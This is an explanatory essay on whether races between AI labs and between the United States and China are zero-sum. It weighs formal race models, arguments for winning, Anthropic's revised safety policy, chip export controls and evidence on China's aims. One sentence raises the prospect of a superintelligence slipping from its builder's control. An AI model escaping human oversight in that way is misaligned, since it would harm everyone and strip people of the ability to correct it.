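# The Zero-Sum Framing of AI Races Between Labs and Nations

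## What would make an AI race zero-sum

The zero-sum framing of AI development is the view that one company or country will win a race to build the most powerful AI, and that its rivals will lose whatever it gains. People apply this view to the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that compete to build the most capable models, and to the United States and China, which compete for the economic and military advantages that such models may bring.

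The races between labs and between nations were both in the news in autumn 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced their support. The obstacle, they write, is that each company may reason that a rival will press ahead if it slows down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who did not think they could safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, saw competition between the United States and China intensifying.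 In the week when Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Liu and Widder (2026) asked in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* how real the race is.

These rivals clearly compete, but whether one side's gain must be another's loss is a narrower question that requires a few definitions to answer.

### Zero-sum, positive-sum and winner-take-all

A situation is zero-sum when one side's gains always equal the other sides' losses. A poker game among friends is zero-sum in money because every dollar one player wins is a dollar another player loses. A situation is positive-sum when at least one possible outcome leaves every side better off than another possible outcome. The term "winner-take-all" describes only how the prize is divided, with all of it going to whoever comes first.

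A race that only one side can win is not necessarily zero-sum. *Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) gives the example of a tennis match. One player wins and the other loses, but both may go home fitter and better at tennis. They therefore have a common interest in playing the match rather than injuring each other beforehand.

In an AI race, the competitors' common interest is mostly in avoiding a catastrophe. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing for a commercial prize that favours whoever arrives first, where a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the stakes of all three. If they race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes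 into research, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability falls to about 4%. These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example and does not offer them as estimates. The model is useful here because it shows how companies competing for a prize can all do better, in expectation, under a common rule.

The winner-take-all claim may be wrong. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that several developers might reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, or that espionage and independent discovery might make the technology impossible to monopolise. There is a separate dispute over whether a lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. Even if it could, the race would not necessarily be zero-sum.

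### Zero-sum bias

Zero-sum bias is intuitively judging a situation to be zero-sum when it is not. Meegan (2010) introduced the term in *Zero-sum bias* and tested for the bias at the University of Guelph in Canada, which forbids instructors to ration high grades. If every student in a course does excellent work, every student should get an A.

Meegan asked 556 undergraduates to imagine a course in which 20 students each give a graded presentation. The participants saw a chart of the first 19 grades and predicted the twentieth. Half saw mostly high grades, and the other half saw grades spread evenly around the middle. Those who saw mostly high grades predicted fewer As and Bs, and more Ds and Fs, than those who saw the even spread, as though the good grades had run out. A run of high grades suggests lenient marking, so it should have raised their predictions.

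The error occurred in only one direction. In a follow-up with 308 students, a run of low grades did not lead them to expect a high one. Meegan also reduced the error by reminding some students of the grading policy. They then predicted fewer Ds and Fs, although their predictions of As and Bs did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that the bias exists but weak evidence about how ministers or chief executives think about AI. The race framing is an instance of the bias only if people believe that a rival's progress is their own loss and the actual payoffs make that belief false. At Guelph, a written rule determined whether the belief was false. AI development has no such rule, so anyone who calls the race framing a bias is already assuming that the payoffs aren't zero-sum. Meegan worried that publicity for the bias would lead people to dismiss correct zero-sum judgements. He gave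 the example of a proposed trade agreement, whose defenders have to show that it will probably benefit both sides, not just that trade has often done so.

Racing does not prove that the racers are biased. A company can see that everyone would gain from slowing down and still race because it does not trust the others to slow down. Some rivals may also care about staying ahead. Meegan recounts a 1978 experiment in which people allotted money to a member of their own group and a member of another. They preferred options that widened the gap between the two, even when their own side got less money. He counts this as zero-sum thinking, but a government that values a lead over its rival for its own sake has not misread its payoffs. That preference makes its payoffs more opposed to its rival's, and a useful model of an AI race needs to represent how opposed they are.

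### A model of a race with a shared danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of an AI race. It was a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, and much of the later mathematical work on AI races starts from it.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

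Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Later work uses the same quantity under other names. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries, it is the degree to which the losing country ends up subordinate to the winner.

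Each team draws its capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. A larger µ makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking, because dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. Doing so rarely changes who wins if µ is 10, but almost entirely determines the winner if µ is close to 0.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one where nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

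- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, as against losing to a rival, is worth *se* to the team, because its own AI is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The cut therefore gains it ε*se*/µ.
- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The cut therefore costs it ε/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

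*s* = µ/(*en*).

That holds when µ is below *en*. When µ is *en* or more, no team benefits from cutting corners, so every team chooses *s* = 1. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when everyone else is being careful, because a careful rival's AI will probably work, so there is more to gain by beating it.

When µ = 1, two teams with enmity *e* = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. At *e* = 0.5, the same teams choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. With five teams, the risk is 80% at *e* = 1 and 60% at *e* = 0.5, so halving enmity reduces the risk far less in the more crowded race.

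### Why full enmity does not make the race zero-sum

Even at *e* = 1, where a team gets nothing out of a rival's success, the race is not pure conflict, because the total payoff is not constant. Two teams' payoffs add up to 1 when the winner's AI works and to 0 after a disaster, and how often disasters happen depends on how the teams behave.

In the two-team example at µ = 1, each team wins half the time in equilibrium and its AI works half the time, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time but would expect 0.5. This makes the situation positive-sum by the definition above, although only one team can win and each would rather see its rival fail. But neither team can reach the better outcome alone, because if one chooses complete safety, the other does better by reducing its own safety.

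An AI race between two teams could become zero-sum in two ways. One is for enmity, *e*, to rise well past 1, to 2. A rival's success would then be as far below a disaster as one's own success is above it, and the teams' payoffs would add up to the same total in every outcome. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer disaster to a rival's triumph, but leave them out of the model. The other way is to remove the risk of disaster. If the AI is certain to work whoever builds it, the two teams' payoffs always add up to 2 − *e*, and for any enmity above zero, they compete only over who wins.

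A person can reasonably believe that an AI race is zero-sum, or close to it, if they think either that the shared danger is negligible or that losing would be much worse than catastrophe. Much of the disagreement over the race framing is about whether these claims about the world are true.

### What teams know about each other

The best-known result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compare the case of total ignorance with one in which each team privately knows its own capability and one in which every team's capability is public. Their formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 1:

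| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

With private information, a weak team knows it must take risks to have a chance of winning, while a strong one can be somewhat careful. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams at *e* = 0.5, this is *x*/1.5. The stronger team wins, and the stronger of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages 0.44, which leaves the 56% risk.

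With public information, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up must lower its own safety to *s* − Δ to draw level, and winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up stops chasing when the two are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can maintain that level of safety and still win. At *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety. Two randomly drawn teams are at least 0.5 apart a quarter of the time, and the risk averages 42% over all possible gaps.

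According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas support only the narrower claim that ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as it is for both pairs of mild rivals in the table, but for bitter rivals it can be more dangerous. With two teams at *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 33% when knowledge is private and 42% when it is public. As µ grows, a race with private knowledge turns reckless only if every team happens to be weak, which soon becomes very unlikely, while a race with public knowledge turns reckless whenever the top two teams are close.

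The effect of adding teams also depends on what the teams know. Extra teams always increase the danger when teams have no information or when all information is public. When information is private and µ is high, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger, because a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. Gan uses a different model and finds that each additional company makes all of them race harder.

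### What the model assumes

In the 2016 journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman drew practical lessons on the condition that their results persist "in more realistic models and analysis", but only some of the results do.

A simple model of an AI race assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and is the only winner. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the state with the lower score sometimes wins. In this version, ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side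 reduces its own chance of winning by being careful, while the added safety benefits both.

In the 2013 model, which is what Fudenberg and Koh call static, the teams choose once and can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies adjust their speed continuously, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is moderate, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is. Secrecy also has a different effect in this model, because a company that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. That is a serious reason not to read the 2013 result as general advice to keep rivals uninformed.

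The model also assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range and feels the same enmity towards every other team. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of competing states, treats a leader and a laggard separately. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't deploy the dangerous technology until it has caught up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is also fixed during the race. They suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, but their equations don't include these measures. If racing itself makes rivals more hostile, which seems plausible between governments, the true danger is higher than the model's estimate.

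Finally, the teams cannot make a deal. *Racing to the Precipice* briefly mentions agreements that would let rivals move away from a dangerous equilibrium, but the teams in its model have nothing to offer and no way to make promises. In *The IAEA Solution*, a later model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the laggard can give up one kind of technology in exchange for some of the leader's other discoveries. Under some conditions, both sides keep to this pact out of self-interest, without anyone enforcing it.

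## The case for winning the race

Most people who want the United States, or a particular company, to win the AI race accept that powerful AI could harm everyone, and they don't usually argue that the race is zero-sum. They argue that whoever is ahead can build powerful AI carefully and set terms for the rest. In the model of competing teams, a leader well ahead of the runner-up can take more safety precautions and still win. The case for winning applies the same reasoning to real countries and companies.

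### A military lead and a later settlement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series on the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Its geopolitics chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts from the claim that superintelligence will determine who holds military power.

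Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers doing a century's worth of military research in less than a decade, so that each year of lead is worth more than ten years of ordinary progress. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a country two or three years ahead on superintelligence would have a similar advantage, and could even disable a rival's nuclear weapons by finding submarines with better sensors, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for every missile.

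That would be a decisive strategic advantage, but the Gulf War is weak evidence for it, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition bombed it for more than five weeks before the ground war began. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, because many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt with a cyberattack. Amodei, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would fail, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

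Aschenbrenner next argues that China could catch up, either by building its own superintelligence or by stealing an American one. In 2024 China could make AI chips that cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. It had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centres first. American labs had better algorithms, which might soon be worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in computing power. But Aschenbrenner considered their security so poor that China could steal the algorithms or a finished model. He thought someone could pass on the essential recipe in a one-hour call.

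Two years later, building looks harder for China than he expected. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Stealing still looks feasible. RAND, a research institute, has described a security standard that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, but considers it "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this when it explained a change to its safety policy.

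The last part of Aschenbrenner's argument is that a large lead would give the United States time for safety work. A developer may need to pause for six months at a critical moment, or devote much of its computing power to safety research. He thinks the United States could do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly race on for fear of China. He has little hope for a treaty in this period, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He argues that Cold War arms control was more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by secretly building more.

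Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of weapons. His precedent is the bargain in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for not building bombs. He therefore aims for a positive-sum outcome, but wants the United States to win first.

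The deal is the weakest part of the argument. China would have to trust a country that could by then disarm it, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain what would make the winner keep its promises. China would also have a reason to act before the American lead became decisive, and he expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous".

### Three different finish lines

Amodei proposed a similar strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and called it an "entente". A coalition of democracies would get ahead by securing its own supply of chips and denying chips to adversaries. It would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that RAND uses the same name for the strategy. He considers the strategy contrary to America's own security interests.

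In January 2026 Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would delay them by a few years, and that democracies could use this time to build AI more carefully. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also wanted membership of the coalition to become more attractive until, ideally, the whole world had joined. For Amodei, then, winning means that democracies stay ahead and keep bringing other countries into the coalition. Anthropic avoids calling this a race because the word implies a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

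People at Anthropic also believe that their main rival sees the contest as zero-sum. Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" rather than coexistence. If that is right, offers to share the benefits might change little until China is clearly behind. The strategy also relies on the winners behaving well. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objected that Amodei would give the American military a terrible power. Amodei himself ranks China first among the actors he worries about, competing democracies second, and AI companies further down.

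The Trump administration has a more commercial goal. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled *Winning the Race*, predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Its introduction promises new medicines, materials and industries and does not mention superintelligence. To win, the United States would export complete packages of hardware, models, applications and standards to its allies to keep them from depending on China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes an order that supports these packages with loans and guarantees. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw this as a sharp change from President Biden's approach, which relied heavily on restricting chip exports. The plan would still deny advanced chips to adversaries.

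These goals are zero-sum to different degrees. Only one country can have the power to disarm all the others, but any country could in principle join a coalition. A larger American market share means a smaller one for somebody else, but buyers also benefit and the market can grow.

The goals also lead to different policies. Some people defend selling chips to China by arguing that spreading American technology helps America win. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Exporting the best models can conflict with security even when the customers are allies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration's ad hoc licensing of new models was creating uncertainty abroad, while the European Union was still seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software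 flaws.

### Why a careful company might stay in front

AI companies have their own version of the argument. Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast. A company that takes safety seriously would therefore achieve little by stopping. If it stays ahead, it can study the most capable models, show that precautions are practical and influence what governments require.

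Anthropic relied on this reasoning in February 2026 when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version drops that commitment. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

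Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- Tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too much to call the risk low but not enough to prove that it was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so other companies were unlikely to face the same rules.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, RAND's security standard being an example.

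Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive put it more bluntly to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But the new policy also includes commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. A company would behave this way if it believed that everyone would gain from restraint but that it would lose by restraining itself alone. In the company argument for staying in front, the race is therefore positive-sum.

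The argument also depends on a careful company having more influence in first place than slightly behind. Anthropic's best evidence of influence doesn't support this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. A stronger reason for staying near the front is that safety researchers need access to capable models, though they might not need the best one.

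Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning because he thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, described a vicious cycle in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*: looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Whether a pause by one careful company would make the world safer depends partly on how quickly others would take its place.

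### Self-improving AI and the size of a lead

Every version of the case assumes that a lead lasts long enough to be useful. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years around the arrival of superintelligence, while lasting dominance of world markets would require one that lasts through many generations of models. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that tighter controls might extend this lead to 12 to 24 months.

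A lead could also grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its more capable successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that this could give the leader a runaway advantage. He wrote in January 2026 that the process had already started, with AI writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its work on the next models. He thought that in one or two years, a generation of AI might be able to build its successor without human help. His account of his own company is not an independent measurement.

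Faster progress widens a lead only if rivals don't speed up as well. Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace. If the rival keeps its old pace for a year, it ends up 18 months behind at that pace. If it then doubles its pace too, it can cover that distance in nine months, so the leader's year of faster progress has added only three months to the lead. If both had doubled their pace at the start, the lead would have shrunk to three months, though each month would have brought twice as much progress as before.

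Anthropic's closest rivals have probably sped up as well. According to Amodei, AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies by June 2026. Writing code is only part of AI research, so this doesn't show how much faster any of these companies is moving. But if they all have the same help, self-improvement may speed up the whole field without giving one company a lasting lead.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and the two expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit further gains. Unless self-improvement brings exponential returns, rivals would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

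### Leaky ideas and scarce chips

Arbel and Tokson object more basically that the race has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, whereas military AI capabilities keep accumulating. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into lasting subordination. Aschenbrenner does have an answer, since his settlement rests on an advantage so large that China has no choice but to negotiate. But that makes military domination the finish line, which is much more than most people would mean by "winning the race".

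They also argue that a leader's discoveries help its rivals catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and competitors shifted their efforts to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months after o1.

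Rivals can also learn from a finished model through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their own research, so rivals may also gain some of the benefit of self-improvement.

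Four months is far less than the two years Aschenbrenner wants. But it is a single case, and Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, citing stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on advanced chips. Both depend on industrial capacity, enormous investment and know-how that is hard to write down, whereas AI discoveries spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

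Supporters of chip controls can use this concession, because the most advanced AI runs on chips made with that lithography. A rival that copies an idea still needs the hardware to use it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests viewing AI competition in terms of "choke points" in the supply chain. He notes that even the United States relies on Dutch lithography machines and factories in Taiwan, so it can't keep control of chips without its allies. Anthropic argues that more computing power also leads to better algorithms, because it lets a lab run more experiments. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate. But they agree that a sustainable lead may depend on chip design, lithography, data centres and power.

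The United States has far more computing power than China, but by Anthropic's own estimate this has given it a lead of perhaps only several months. Anthropic blames distillation, chip smuggling and a gap in export controls, which covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. It cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. If Anthropic is right, closing these loopholes should widen the lead.

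According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese labs name a shortage of computing power as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic's reading deserves some caution because the company would gain commercially from controls that slow its competitors. Nobody yet knows how long a lead that much computing power would give the United States over rivals who can still copy ideas.

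## The case against describing AI as a race

Critics of the race framing doubt a premise of the case for winning, that China is trying to build superintelligence first or soon will be. They also think that describing AI development as a contest with a finish line and one winner does harm even if the description is wrong.

### Talking, racing and winning

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early case against describing AI as a race. They considered the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of an actual one. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. In slides for a later presentation, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed what happens if somebody wins as a separate concern.

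Describing AI as a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because officials who believe in a race start to see precautions as delays. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, warns that developers may treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them. *Against the new space race* argues that comparing AI to the space race makes it look zero-sum, pressures governments to regulate less, and favours short-term economic interests over wider social needs.

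An actual race gives everyone a reason to cut corners on safety and can also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about which is stronger, and each could go to war expecting to win. The paper argues that either superpower is unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over an AI programme that looked harmless, but might take that risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

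Winning the race also carries risks. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States. If the winner could not control the superintelligence it had built, everyone would lose.

Describing AI development differently could reduce the harm done by race rhetoric, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a country that had already won the race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked at what AI researchers could do about the risks, and at descriptions of AI development that might encourage collaboration. In his slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes an ideal in which a global cooperative venture develops AI that matches humans in every area, and people everywhere are convinced that they will share the benefits. For now, he suggests working on rhetoric, openness and engagement with other countries. Arbel and Tokson, writing in Lawfare, would keep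 the idea of American leadership but define it as making AI that is more useful, reliable and safe.

These alternatives need evidence too. Calling AI a shared project is inaccurate if governments are competing hard.

### How talk of a race can start one

Critics most often warn that race talk is self-fulfilling. CNAS (2019) argued that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, and that this, rather than falling behind, was the real danger for any country. Verity Harding, formerly DeepMind's head of policy, made much the same argument in a 2026 collection, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

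Scholars of international relations call this mechanism a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. Suppose American officials believe that China is racing, so they cut off its supply of chips and spend more on military AI. They see this as defence, but Chinese officials see a rival holding their country back while arming itself, so they spend more on their own AI and chips. The Americans then take that spending as proof that China was racing. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might act pre-emptively if it took Western talk of AI domination seriously.

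The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules over the next two years. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), this made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and developers adapted. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules. The restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, according to Phenomenal World (2025).

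R1 then alarmed Washington. Liu and Widder recall that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, and his adviser David Sacks said the model showed that Trump was right to do so.

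This sequence shows that each side reacts to the other. But it began with a ban on selling chips, and Chinese companies would have reacted to that whatever American officials had said. They reacted by making cheaper and more efficient models, which is not the same as joining a race to superintelligence.

Armstrong and colleagues' model helps to show when a false alarm would turn into a lasting race. Two teams with enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, who know nothing about either team's capability, both choose complete safety. If one team wrongly expects its rival to choose a safety level of only 0.5, its best reply is to lower its own to about 0.67. The rival's best reply to that is about 0.78, and the first team's best reply is then about 0.85. If each can see what the other does, both gradually return to complete safety. The scare lasts only if the teams can't check on each other, or if it makes them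 more hostile. At enmity 1, both settle at 0.5 even when neither is mistaken about the other.

Race talk does most damage when it makes losing seem unbearable, or when it discourages the contacts through which rivals could correct their mistakes. There is some evidence of the second effect. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer, reports an exchange at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, just after the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. That is one person's remark, but American officials would not easily notice the harm it describes.

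### Is China racing for superintelligence?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a later essay in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the US–China race largely "a fiction". He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and it isn't clear that China is trying. He does think that AI labs, most of them American, are racing each other to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people.

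Yi-Ling Liu's article points out that the AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government's most comprehensive AI strategy, never refers to AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even this wording may overstate the plan's ambition, because the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and is less loaded than the English one.

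Such documents are good evidence of what the state wants most officials and companies to work on, but they wouldn't reveal a secret programme. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, reads China's public position more suspiciously, arguing that China is behind in the most advanced models and in hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. On this view, China expects that Americans will obey any treaty and that the Communist Party will make sure its own side does not. NIPP compares this to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet arms control.

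If NIPP is right, China's diplomacy reveals little about its aims. The Irish Times' *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026) reports that China has formed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to promote AI governance. A country might do this because it fears AI, wants to restrain its rivals, or wants to write the rules itself. NIPP's suspicion applies less to the AI+ Initiative, which gives instructions to people in China, because a plan written to mislead foreigners would also mislead the officials who have to carry it out.

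Yi-Ling Liu considers central control of a country's computing power necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to establish it. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, because actions are harder to fake than words. It is weaker evidence against a race. Private companies run the American effort with their own data centres, so by the same test the United States would not be racing either.

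The evidence on the other side comes mainly from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. That shows ambition in China's AI industry, but not that the government shares it, and company heads have investors and recruits to impress. They may also mean different things by AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world, so they doubt that larger language models will be enough.

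Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

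Low spending could mean that Chinese companies don't want to race or that they can't. Chan attributes the low spending to both limited capital and American export controls. If the controls are the main reason, some of these companies might race harder once they could get more chips.

Chinese models are still close behind American ones. Tran (2025) cites David Sacks's estimate that the gap is three to six months, which is not far from Anthropic's estimate. A small gap shows what Chinese developers can do, though some of that may come from copying. But it is weak evidence of what they or their government are aiming for. A country could race as hard as possible and still be years behind, or it could stay close for ordinary commercial reasons.

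Most likely, the Chinese government wants AI to make the country richer and stronger but has not committed itself to building superintelligence first, while some Chinese companies would like to try. Rendall and colleagues similarly think China "does not yet appear bent on racing". They add that the United States hasn't raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

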